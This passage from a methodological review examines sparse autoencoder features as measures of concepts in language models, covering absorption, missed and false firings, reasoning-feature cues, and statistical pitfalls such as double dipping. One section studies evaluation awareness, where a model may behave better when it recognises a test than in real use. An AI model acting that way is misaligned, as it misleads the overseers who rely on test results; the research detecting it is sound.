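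The true averages are probably lower, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90 percent of their shortened examples. These filters removed 51 percent of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79 percent in the largest. The method also tends to miss absorption. If an L feature is off on "lion", its examples will not show it firing on "lion", so a model that imitates them is unlikely to write about lions. A feature can therefore score well on texts like its own examples while staying off on many other texts that fit its label.

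### Adding an adjective

A feature that fires on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" can switch off in "This is a yellow shovel", although the phrase still describes a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 sequences of phrases. They added up to five compatible adjectives to a noun and read the features only at the noun. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the features active for the noun alone switched off. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, but models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar trends.

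Bolik and colleagues ran the same autoencoder on vectors from earlier layers to see whether the lost features had been active there. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active before, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early and late layers.

A lost feature's raw score, or pre-activation, is strongly negative if the vector now points away from what the feature detects, and near zero if the vector contains little of it in either direction. Of the lost features that had been active earlier, about 80 percent had scores near zero at the noun and few had strongly negative scores, so the signal had mostly faded rather than reversed. Features that had never been active earlier showed no such simple pattern.

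The cause is unclear. Bolik and colleagues do not think overlap between the features' directions is enough to explain losses this large. Absorption also seems insufficient, because the trends were similar in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train a small dictionary of general features inside a larger one and are less prone to absorption. TopK dictionaries cannot pass the test, because they keep a fixed number of features active, so a feature that becomes active for "yellow" must replace another.

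Some of the lost features probably should have switched off. For example, a feature for nouns directly after an article should be active on the noun in "a shovel" but not in "a yellow shovel". Because the study counts every feature active on the noun, the 20 to 60 percent figure doesn't estimate how often a shovel feature misses shovels. The result still shows a risk in making inactive contexts by editing active ones, since an edit can turn the feature off without removing the concept.

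### The dispute over how to measure absorption

Chanin and colleagues' test for absorption starts from words whose first letter a probe classifies correctly but on which all the features for that letter are inactive. They estimate the effect of ablating each of the other features. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe's direction and its effect clearly exceeds the next largest. They consider the resulting count an underestimate, because the test misses cases where several features jointly absorb the letter or the main feature still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to another token.

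The SAEBench version calculates, without ablation, how much each feature contributes to the vector's component along the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a form of this version in which full absorption requires the main features to be off and a single other feature to supply at least 40 percent of that component.

Most of what is known about absorption comes from studies of first-letter identification. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák applied both tests to a different concept, whether a word is capitalized. The projection test found a single dominant substitute for 12 percent of 130 candidate words in Gemma 2, compared with 3 percent for random directions. The ablation test found none among 727 candidates in the 2-billion-parameter model and none among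 273 in the 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model identified capitalized words with 91 percent accuracy, and the ablation test found absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither the model nor the test was simply failing.

Dvořák suspects that capitalization is spread over several features and that the projection test picks out one the model doesn't rely on. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one property in one family of autoencoders, and 12 percent is only slightly above the random baseline.

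The word itself causes further confusion. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, point out that papers use "absorption" for different things, and their own theory concerns a general feature that replaces specific ones. Suppose $k$ fruits are present, each represented by a shared fruit direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features for the fruits cost $k\lambda$ and leave no error. A single fruit feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

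$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In that case the dictionary has no feature for pears, while in Chanin and colleagues' case it has a fruit feature that does not activate on pears.

For a behavioural comparison, it hardly matters why the feature is inactive. A text that contains the concept contaminates the inactive set whether one other feature, several or none fired in place of the expected one. A low absorption rate on either test is therefore not evidence that the feature is highly sensitive.

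### How missed cases dilute the effect

Suppose the behaviour depends only on the concept, with an average of $m_1$ where it is present and $m_0$ where it is absent. Let PPV be the share of active contexts that contain the concept, and NPV the share of inactive contexts that lack it. Each set is then a mixture:

$$E[Y \mid \text{active}] = \text{PPV}\, m_1 + (1-\text{PPV})\, m_0$$

$$E[Y \mid \text{inactive}] = (1-\text{NPV})\, m_1 + \text{NPV}\, m_0$$

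Subtracting gives

$$\Delta = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

The measured effect is the true effect times a factor that equals 1 only if both sets are pure. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, a paper on economic data labelled by language models, Farahat (2026) gives an equivalent formula and traces it to Aigner (1973).

PPV and NPV depend on how common the concept is. If a share $p$ of the texts contain it, and the feature fires on a share $s$ of those (its sensitivity) and on a share $f$ of the others, then

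$$\text{PPV} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f} \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f) + p(1-s)}$$

Take a feature that catches half of the texts with the concept and fires on only 0.01 percent of the rest:

| Texts that contain the concept | PPV | NPV | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83.3% | 99.9% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 94.7% | 0.95 |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 82.4% | 0.82 |
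| 60% | over 99.9% | 57.1% | 0.57 |

When the concept is rare, missing half of its occurrences does almost no harm, because the missed texts are a tiny share of the inactive set. False firings are the greater danger for rare concepts. When the concept is common, the missed texts make up a large part of the inactive set. Epidemiologists have the same problem with vaccination records. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* shows that unrecorded vaccinations matter most when coverage is high, and wrongly recorded ones when it is low.

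Similar controls remove confounding, but they also contain the concept more often, which moves the comparison towards the bottom of the table and shrinks the measured effect. If the true effect is 20 points, a pool in which 60 percent of texts contain the concept gives a measured effect of about 11. Random contexts from a corpus where 1 percent of texts do would give 19.5 points plus whatever confounding adds. If the active set comes from that whole corpus and only the controls come from the similar pool, the true effect is multiplied by 0.981 + 0.571 − 1 = 0.55, which again gives about 11 points.

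Dividing the measured effect by the factor undoes the dilution only if the feature misses texts at random with respect to the behaviour. Farahat describes a case where the misses were not random. A language model labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not, and it missed 55 percent of the remote ones. The jobs it missed paid about 8 percent more than those it caught, because they tended to be better jobs with long postings that mentioned remote work only once. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was about 9 percent instead of 15. About two thirds of that error came from which jobs the model missed, rather than how many. Checking only the postings labelled remote would not have revealed the problem, since nearly all of those labels were right.

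A feature could easily be selective in the same way. If a side-effects feature fires on blunt warnings but misses passing mentions, and the model hedges more after blunt warnings, the measured effect will be too large. With a sensitivity of 50 percent and a rare concept, it will be too large by about half the difference in hedging between the texts the feature catches and those it misses.

### Finding and handling the missed cases

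Researchers who train their own autoencoder can try to make its features more reliable. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors when a text is paraphrased. On new texts, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss in reconstruction, but the same objective did not help in Gemma 2 9B. Most researchers use released autoencoders, so they have to address the problem through their choice of contexts.

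The most direct approach is to look for the concept in the inactive set with a language-model judge or a probe. A sample is enough to estimate NPV. If 30 percent of the inactive contexts contain the concept, checking 200 of them estimates that share with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The judge should see only the context, because seeing the model's response could bias its labels. In Farahat's study, the relationship between pay and a person's classification of jobs as remote was about three times as steep when the person could see the salaries as when they were hidden, although Farahat considers this difference suggestive rather than conclusive.

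Inactive contexts in which the judge finds the concept are worth keeping as a separate group rather than deleting. Suppose the model hedges in 62 percent of the active contexts and 42 percent of the inactive contexts without the concept. If it hedges in about 60 percent of the separate group, the hedging accompanies the concept, and the feature is only an imperfect marker of the concept. A rate near 42 percent would suggest that hedging depends on something more specific, which the feature does detect.

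When a concept is split across several features, it helps to group them and count a context as active if any feature in the group fires. Tian and colleagues suggest that such groups may represent a concept with higher sensitivity than single features, but the features' false firings also add up. Suppose grouping ten features raises sensitivity from 50 to 80 percent and the false-firing rate from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. The factor (the share of active contexts that contain the concept minus the share of inactive contexts that do) improves from 0.57 to 0.77 if 60 percent of texts contain the concept, but worsens from 0.98 to 0.89 if 1 percent do. Grouping therefore makes most sense when the controls are similar to the active contexts, because the concept is then more likely to be common in the texts being compared. Any later ablation should cover the whole group.

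A researcher can also use the raw scores to exclude uncertain cases. In a TopK dictionary, these are contexts where the feature is only just above the cutoff, or where its score is positive but not among the top $k$. In a JumpReLU dictionary, they are contexts where the score is positive but below the feature's threshold. In Huang and colleagues' tests on seven GPT-2 layers, the distance above the cutoff predicted which active features a paraphrase would switch off, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.85.

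Raw scores do not reveal every missed case. Many of the features that Bolik and colleagues lost had scores near zero, which is also expected where the concept is absent. An L feature that has lost "lion" to absorption scores at or below zero on that word, so the missed case can be found only by checking for the concept itself. Leaving out borderline contexts also limits the result to texts in which the feature is clearly on or clearly off, and the concept may be most explicit in those texts.

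## When a feature fires although the concept is absent

False firings put texts without the concept into the active set. If the behaviour depends only on the concept, this just shrinks the measured effect, according to the dilution formula. But the false firings may have something else in common that also affects the behaviour. Suppose a feature is labelled "backtracking", meaning that a writer drops one approach and tries another, but it fires on the word "wait". Its active set then consists of texts containing "wait", and any effect of the word on the model's behaviour counts as an effect of backtracking. The measured effect can be large even if backtracking makes no difference.

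Reasoning is the best-studied case. Researchers have looked for reasoning features by comparing other text with chains of thought, in which a model works through a problem step by step. But chains of thought also differ from other text in style, with frequent use of "wait", "let" and "first, I need to".

### Inserting a feature's strongest tokens

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features found this way respond to the reasoning or to the style. They took chains of thought from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and ordinary text from the Pile, all cut to 64 tokens. For each feature they recorded the highest activation in every text and calculated Cohen's $d$:

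$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

$d$ is the difference between the two average activations, divided by their pooled standard deviation so that features with different scales are comparable. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$, whose average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main runs. These averages are somewhat inflated because the features were the best of at least 16,000.

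Next, they found the tokens on which each feature was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into 500 texts from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting short sequences. They calculated $d$ again between the texts with and without the insertion, and classed each feature by the method that raised its activation most. The shares below are for the 14 main runs, with 100 features in each.

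| Rise in activation after insertion | Average share of features | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of at least 0.8) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted tokens activated 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features across 22 configurations of model, layer, text collection and ranking method. That range covers only the 14 main runs, and the range for all 22 is 43 to 96 percent. These percentages include features whose activation rose only slightly. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8 percent of the features showed a large rise.

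Even the small rises are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 texts in each group the standard error of $d$ is only about 0.06. The comparison with untouched text is a bigger weakness, because some features may respond to any three stray tokens at the start of a passage. Inserting unrelated tokens would have shown how many do.

The test shows that a few tokens are enough to activate a feature, but it doesn't rule out other triggers. A feature that responded both to real reasoning and to the bare word "wait" would be in the top row. Even such a feature is a problem for someone building an active set, because every text containing "wait" would be included.

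In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for the mathematics collection and the top 100 for the general questions had only 11 to 32 features in common. A feature for reasoning in general should be on both lists, so here too each list probably reflects the style of its collection, much as the apparent meaning of a BERT neuron changed with the corpus.

The share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens takes less work to measure, but seems to be a poor substitute for inserting tokens. The share was lowest, at 40 percent, in a run where 90 percent of the features responded to inserted tokens, and highest, at 71 percent, in a run where only 64 percent did.

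### Counterexamples, paraphrases and steering

Inserted words can't expose a feature that responds to a sentence pattern or a tone. For the features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, guess what each one detects. Gemini then wrote five texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning that should not activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a success if the feature's activation reached half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early once there were three successes of each kind.

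Gemini classed none of the 248 features tested in the main runs as a genuine reasoning feature. One of them, number 13118 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, fired on a plan to multiply 63 by 400 in two steps. Gemini suggested that it detects words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step instructions, and the feature also fired on a text about packing china in which the narrator wraps the plates separately.

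The china text arguably does contain reasoning, since the narrator plans a task in order. Some of the paraphrases also lose what they were supposed to keep. One paraphrase for the same feature states that patterns such as powers of ten make multiplying large numbers simpler, but it doesn't multiply anything, so a feature for carrying out a calculation should be off there.

The standard is also strict. Three counterexamples of each kind, in as many as 50 attempts, count against a feature, however rare such texts are in a real corpus. Many good features might fail, since even the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other landmarks. Ma and colleagues do not report running the same procedure on features for simpler concepts, which would show how many fail. Their result is good evidence that "reasoning" is the wrong label for these features, but it does not measure what share of an active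 set lacks reasoning. Measuring that requires judging a random sample of the active contexts.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three features, adding the feature's direction at twice the feature's highest activation. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems was 26.7 percent without steering and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 percent with it. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. They describe the changes as minimal in the abstract, which does not fit the GPQA results well. Two of those results are below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably damaged the model's answers in general. It is therefore weak evidence about what the features represent, and they treat it as a supplement.

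### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

There is also a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. In Ma and colleagues' simplified model, the vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is the same in all reasoning texts, such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. The varied part is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, so each direction gets only a small amount, typically about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. The dictionary is perfect, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, all perpendicular to each other. The activations $z_i$ are those that minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

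$$\Big\|h - \sum_i z_i v_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

With perpendicular directions, the best solution shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue is a single large component, so it keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The varied content consists of many small components, and most of them fall below the cutoff when $k$ is large. The theorem puts a limit on the expected squared length of what survives:

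$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

This shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps 81 percent of its squared length. By the exact formula in the proof, the varied content keeps 72 percent if it spreads over four directions, 15 percent over 100 and about 1 percent over 400. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK dictionaries, where a fixed number of active features can cover only a small part of content that spreads over many directions.

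Unlike absorption, this mechanism does not require one concept to be a special case of another, but it does require reasoning to have no stable direction of its own. If the vectors for all reasoning shared some component, that component would replace $v_1$ in the equations, and sparsity would favour it just as much. The theorem explains why a sparse code keeps whatever is constant, but experiments have to determine whether the constant part of reasoning is a word. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, while a real autoencoder has to learn its directions. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests rather than as a description of training.

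### A feature that responds to varied prompts

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They gave models the same school mathematics questions with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking only for the answer. They read the features at the first step of the answer, before the model had written any reasoning, so words in the chain of thought could not have activated them. From the features that differed most between the prompts, they kept those that improved the model's answers when used for steering.

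When Llama 3.1 8B was prompted to give only the answer, steering with one such feature at the first step raised its accuracy on new questions from 24.5 to 73.3 percent. Step-by-step prompting gave 79.3 percent.

He et al. then tried other prompts. Asking the model to think carefully, to explain its answer or to solve the problem carefully also activated the feature, in some cases more than asking for steps did. Another prompt asked the model to imitate reasoning by restating the problem step by step, with expressions such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore", and then to answer without calculating. The feature was even less active with this prompt than with the one asking only for the answer. He et al. conclude that the feature is linked to reasoning and not to surface formatting.

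However, the prompts also differ in their instructions for giving the answer. Every prompt that activated the feature includes an instruction to finish with a sentence beginning "Therefore, the answer is". The answer-only prompt and the imitation prompt, as He and colleagues print it, lack this instruction and instead include one to give the answer "directly". The feature could be responding to either phrase. A simple test would be to add the instruction about the final sentence to the imitation prompt.

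In their example, steering with the feature also made "Let" the most likely first word of the answer. Before steering, numbers and a dollar sign had been most likely. Ma and colleagues warn that a feature may only promote a cue word, and that the model then continues as it usually does after that word. Starting the answer with "Let" without steering would show how much of the improvement comes from the word.

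He and colleagues have stronger evidence, from another model, that some features matter to reasoning. When they suppressed 25 features in Qwen3 4B as it reasoned step by step, accuracy fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent on the mathematics questions and from 98.8 to 62.8 percent on logic puzzles. The answers stayed about as long as before, so the features did more than make them longer. They don't compare this with suppressing 25 other features by a similar amount, which might also have damaged the answers.

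The two papers can both be right. Ma and colleagues chose features only by their association with reasoning text, whereas He and colleagues also required that the features affect the model's answers. The first group showed that words or style in the input text can activate most of its features, and the second showed that one of its features depends on what the prompt asks the model to do next. Neither group ran the other's test on its own features. The test by Ma and colleagues is more relevant to sorting texts into active and inactive sets, because those texts differ in content, not in the requested task.

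The Llama feature would be a poor basis for an active set in any case. Across 200 questions, its highest activation over the first 20 tokens of the answer averaged only 0.10 with step-by-step prompts and 0.01 with answer-only prompts. The standard deviation of 0.41 for the step-by-step prompts suggests that the feature was off in most chains of thought and clearly active in a few.

### Removing the cue and removing the concept

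Inserting a cue into ordinary text tests only one of two cases, because reasoning can also occur without the cue. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes both kinds of text. In its examples, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking.

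The comparison covers five autoencoders, all trained on Qwen3.5 9B. Two work on single tokens. One is an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, and the other, called "Temporal", has training that encourages neighbouring tokens to activate the same features. The other three work on the average vector of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, and Joint-Chunk does both.

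The test covers five kinds of reasoning: backtracking, planning, causal explanation, reasoning from an assumption, and generalizing from examples. By this definition, the text about packing china would probably count as reasoning. A language model wrote 500 passages of each kind. Wang and colleagues used 400 of each to choose one feature per kind for each autoencoder, and set a cutoff that at most 5 percent of ordinary documents exceeded. For each of the remaining 100 passages of each kind, the language model wrote a cue-free version, which keeps the reasoning without the telltale words, and a cue-only version, which keeps such words but drops the reasoning.

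Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66 percent of the cue-free passages. The features from the two token-based autoencoders detected less than 5 percent, although one of these autoencoders, Temporal, had the best average on the original passages. An active set chosen with either feature would have missed nearly all backtracking that avoids the usual words.

Wang and colleagues also compute a score by averaging the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it rejects, over the five kinds of reasoning. The two token-based autoencoders, BatchTopK and Temporal, score 46.6 and 25.9 percent, while three versions of Joint-Chunk score 59.2 to 64.0 percent. Both token-based autoencoders do worse than a feature that never fires, which would score 50 percent by detecting nothing and rejecting everything. Temporal's score implies that its features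 fired on at least 48 percent of the cue-only passages, even if they detected none of the cue-free ones.

The comparison between methods is not quite fair. For the BatchTopK and Temporal features, the language model had to remove the activating words from the cue-free passages and include them in the cue-only passages. It did nothing comparable for the passage-based features, whose cues might be a topic or a tone. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by saying they want to find reasoning that lacks obvious cue words. The low scores of the token-based features are still informative for anyone who uses them, but the size of Mean-Chunk's lead is not.

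Part of the problem is that the test uses the highest activation in a document, so a single word can determine the result. When Wang and colleagues first averaged the BatchTopK backtracking feature's activations over 128-token passages and reset the cutoff, the feature rejected 24 percentage points more of the cue-only texts but detected 31 points fewer of the original ones. Temporal's results changed by at most five points, so averaging doesn't solve the problem in general.

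Features that follow surface patterns seem to be common in ordinary dictionaries. A language-model judge looked at ten strongly activating texts for each of 1,000 random features per autoencoder. A feature passed if the judge found that at least six of its texts shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about words or format could explain. Only 17.2 percent of the BatchTopK features passed, compared with 34.8 percent for Mean-Chunk. Some of the features that failed had no recognisable pattern, so not all of them are surface features.

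### Features that separate tests from real use

A feature can also respond to format, which matters in research on evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results overstate how well it behaves in real use. Researchers could look for this effect by finding a feature that is active on test prompts and comparing the model's behaviour where the feature is active and where it is inactive. But test prompts tend to have numbered options and headings such as "Question" and "Answer", so the feature may be responding to this format, even when the model doesn't recognise a test.

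Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for such features in Gemma 3 1B with prompts that vary format and purpose separately. Test prompts and deployment prompts (those from real use) each come in both a benchmark format and a casual style. The table shows average activations for the three features most active on test prompts relative to deployment prompts.

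| Format | Purpose | Feature 547 | Feature 134 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test | 1.6 | 34.9 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark | Deployment, formal | 1.0 | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark | Deployment, rewritten | 2.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Casual | Test | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.04 |
| Casual | Deployment, formal | 46.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 |
| Casual | Deployment, matched | 13.8 | 44.1 | 1.0 |

Feature 547 follows the form of the prompt, although its averages over formats make it look like a test detector (23.1 on test prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts). The table shows that it is nearly inactive on everything in benchmark format, and in the casual style it is about as active on formal deployment prompts as on tests. Nayan and colleagues describe it as responding to question-and-answer scaffolding, which is hard to reconcile with the low benchmark values. Feature 15800 distinguishes tests in benchmark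 format but is off on casual tests. Its direction promotes words for "statement" in several languages, so it may be responding to how benchmark questions present claims. Feature 134 is the least clear case. It is slightly more active on tests within each format, but its activity depends more on the format.

Nayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only one small model, but it fits their larger results. Gemma 2 9B distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.676, which fell to 0.508, about the level of guessing, on the prompts that vary format and purpose separately. A model's vectors may still encode whether a prompt is a test. For the same model, a probe trained on one set of test and deployment prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions that the model itself classified poorly. In the 1B model, no single feature's direction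 had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the direction of a probe for tests, so the information the probe uses is probably spread over many features.

### Controls that contain the cue

When a feature responds to a cue, a difference in behaviour between its active and inactive sets may be an effect of the cue. Suppose again that the backtracking feature fires on every "wait", and that the behaviour is whether the model expresses doubt in its next sentence. These rates are invented:

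| Context | Model expresses doubt |
|---|---|
| Backtracking with "wait" | 50% |
| "Wait" without backtracking | 40% |
| Backtracking without "wait" | 20% |
| Neither | 10% |

If 80 percent of the active contexts contain backtracking, the model expresses doubt in 48 percent of them. Random inactive contexts nearly all belong in the last row, where the rate is 10 percent, so the measured effect is about 38 points. Backtracking itself adds only 10 points, whether "wait" is present (50 − 40) or absent (20 − 10). Correcting for false firings with the dilution formula increases the error, because dividing by the factor of about 0.8 raises the estimate to almost 48 points.

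Comparing the first and second rows separates the two effects, because the cue is present in both and only the concept changes. But the texts in the second row activate the feature, which is off only where "wait" is missing. Searching the inactive contexts therefore won't find them, however closely the controls resemble the active texts. The researcher has to choose this control by its content and ignore the activation. One way is to have a judge sort the active contexts by whether they contain backtracking, and compare the model's behaviour in the two groups. If nearly all the active contexts contain backtracking, someone has to write texts that have the cue but not the concept, as Wang and colleagues did.

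This requires knowing the cue. Inserting a feature's strongest tokens into unrelated text will reveal a cue that is a word or short phrase, and a language model given the activating texts can suggest a style or format to test. The third row of the table provides a check. If backtracking adds 10 points with the cue and 30 without it, its effect depends on the cue and can't be described by a single number.

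A cue can't always be cleanly separated from the concept. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the words of a chain of thought can be part of how it expresses reasoning. An argument without any "because", "so" or "first" may be harder to follow, for a model as well as for a person. If the model then behaves differently, the reason may be the missing words, or it may be that the rewritten passage contains less of an argument. Readers' ratings of how clearly the reasoning comes through in both versions would help to distinguish these explanations.

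## Choosing features and measuring their effects on the same data

Even with well-chosen contexts, a comparison can show a spurious effect if a researcher searches a whole dictionary for the feature with the largest difference and then reports the difference measured on those same contexts. Among thousands of features unrelated to the behaviour, some will differ between any two groups of texts by chance, and the search will find those features.

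### The largest of many chance differences

Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts and answers 100 others, and a researcher calculates Cohen's $d$ between the two groups for each of 16,384 features. Suppose also that none of these features has anything to do with refusal. For a single feature picked in advance, $d$ would be zero on average, with a standard error of about 0.14. But the largest of the 16,384 values will be about four standard errors above zero:

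$$E[d_{\max}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\; E[Z_{\max}] = 0.141 \times 3.99 \approx 0.56$$

Here $n$ is the number of contexts in each group and $Z_{\max}$ is the largest of 16,384 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The calculation assumes that the features are independent and their activations roughly normal. A $d$ of 0.56 conventionally counts as a medium effect, but the expected $d$ of the same feature on 200 new prompts is zero.

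| Features searched | 100 contexts per group | 1,000 contexts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 16,384 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 262,144 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The search also exaggerates real effects. A feature with a true $d$ of 0.3 can exceed 0.56 in this sample only if chance inflates its estimate, and the estimates that do exceed 0.56 average about 0.62, roughly twice the true value.

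Replacing only the control set removes half of the bias. If the researcher keeps the 100 refused prompts and draws 100 new answered ones, the expected $d$ of the winning feature falls from 0.56 to 0.28. The remaining half is the part of the chance difference that came from the refused prompts. So someone who finds a feature with random controls and then switches to similar controls needs new active contexts too.

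The best-known warning about this error comes from neuroscience, where a brain scan measures around 100,000 small volumes called voxels. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call it double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. In one demonstration, they used all their scans to select voxels that differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified which of two tasks a person was doing with over 90 percent accuracy, but it did equally well when random numbers replaced the scans, because the voxel selection had already used the test half.

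When they selected the voxels without the test data, accuracy for the task fell to chance. The classifier could still identify the category of object the person was looking at with about 75 percent accuracy, so one of the two apparent findings was real. They also found double dipping in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008. The distortion may be small or affect only a side result, so they do not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

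### Permutation tests for sparse activations

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects that using data more than once does not always invalidate a statistical test. This is correct, provided the test accounts for the search.

A permutation test shows how large the maximum $d$ tends to be when the labels are unrelated to the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels "refused" and "answered" among the 200 prompts, recalculates $d$ for every feature, records the largest value, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real maximum exceeds 990 of the shuffled ones, chance would produce a value that large only about 1 percent of the time. Each prompt keeps all its activations together, so the test also accounts for near-duplicate features. The whole search has to run again after every shuffle, because shuffling the labels for the winning feature alone would ignore the other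 16,383.

Sparse activations need such a test because they are far from normally distributed. A feature that is equally active on three of the 200 prompts, all of them refused, and off on the rest has a $d$ of 0.25. The normal approximation gives a 4 percent chance of a value at least this high, but three prompts picked at random will all be refused ones 12 percent of the time. Correlations can be even more fragile. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) points out that one extreme value can create a correlation between two unrelated variables. If a feature is active on only one prompt, the model's behaviour on that prompt determines the correlation.

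The permutation test shows whether the largest difference is bigger than chance would explain, but it does not correct the size of that difference. Estimating the size correctly still requires new contexts. The test also covers only the single best feature, while many studies report a list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that the usual ways of validating features, including ablation, do not control the share of false findings in such a list. It proposes knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features with no link of their own to the outcome. A feature counts as a finding only if its link to the outcome is clearly stronger than its copy's. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers who generate many hypotheses from a dictionary test them all together.

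### Tokens from the same document

All these calculations depend on the number of independent observations, which may be much smaller than the number of tokens. Neighbouring tokens share an author, a topic and most of their preceding text. If 1,000 active tokens come from 50 documents with 20 tokens each, and the correlation between the behaviour at two tokens of the same document is 0.3, the effective sample size is

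$$\frac{1000}{1 + (20-1)\times 0.3} \approx 149$$

The true standard error is then 2.6 times as large as the one a researcher would get by treating the tokens as independent.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent.

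Resampling by document gives a more realistic interval. The researcher draws 50 documents with replacement from the original 50, keeps all the tokens in each, and recalculates the measured effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. With only a handful of documents, the interval is unreliable, and only adding more documents can really fix this.

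The document also matters when splitting data into one part for choosing features and another for testing them. If both parts contain tokens from the same document, a chance pattern in that document can influence the selection and then confirm it. Prompts that share a template can cause the same problem. Guo and colleagues, whose prompts follow templates for tasks such as naming a country's language, acknowledge that their intervals do not account for this.

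### Features that respond to the model's own answer

New data do not help when the feature detects the behaviour itself. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a model hedge, and reads features over both the question and the answer. One feature fires on words such as "may" and "possible". The model hedges in 400 of 1,000 answers, and the feature is active in 380 of these and in 10 of the others. The model hedges in 97 percent of the active contexts and 3 percent of the inactive ones, a measured effect of 94 percentage points. A fresh sample would give about the same result, because the relationship is real. But the result shows only that the feature recognises hedging and does not explain why the model hedged.

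The remedy is to measure the feature's activation before the answer begins. Guo and colleagues read activations on the prompt and measure the probability the model gives the answer. In the hedging example, the feature would then be active only if the question contained hedging words, and the effect might shrink to a few points. BehaviorBox has a related problem because its autoencoder's input includes the probabilities it compares.

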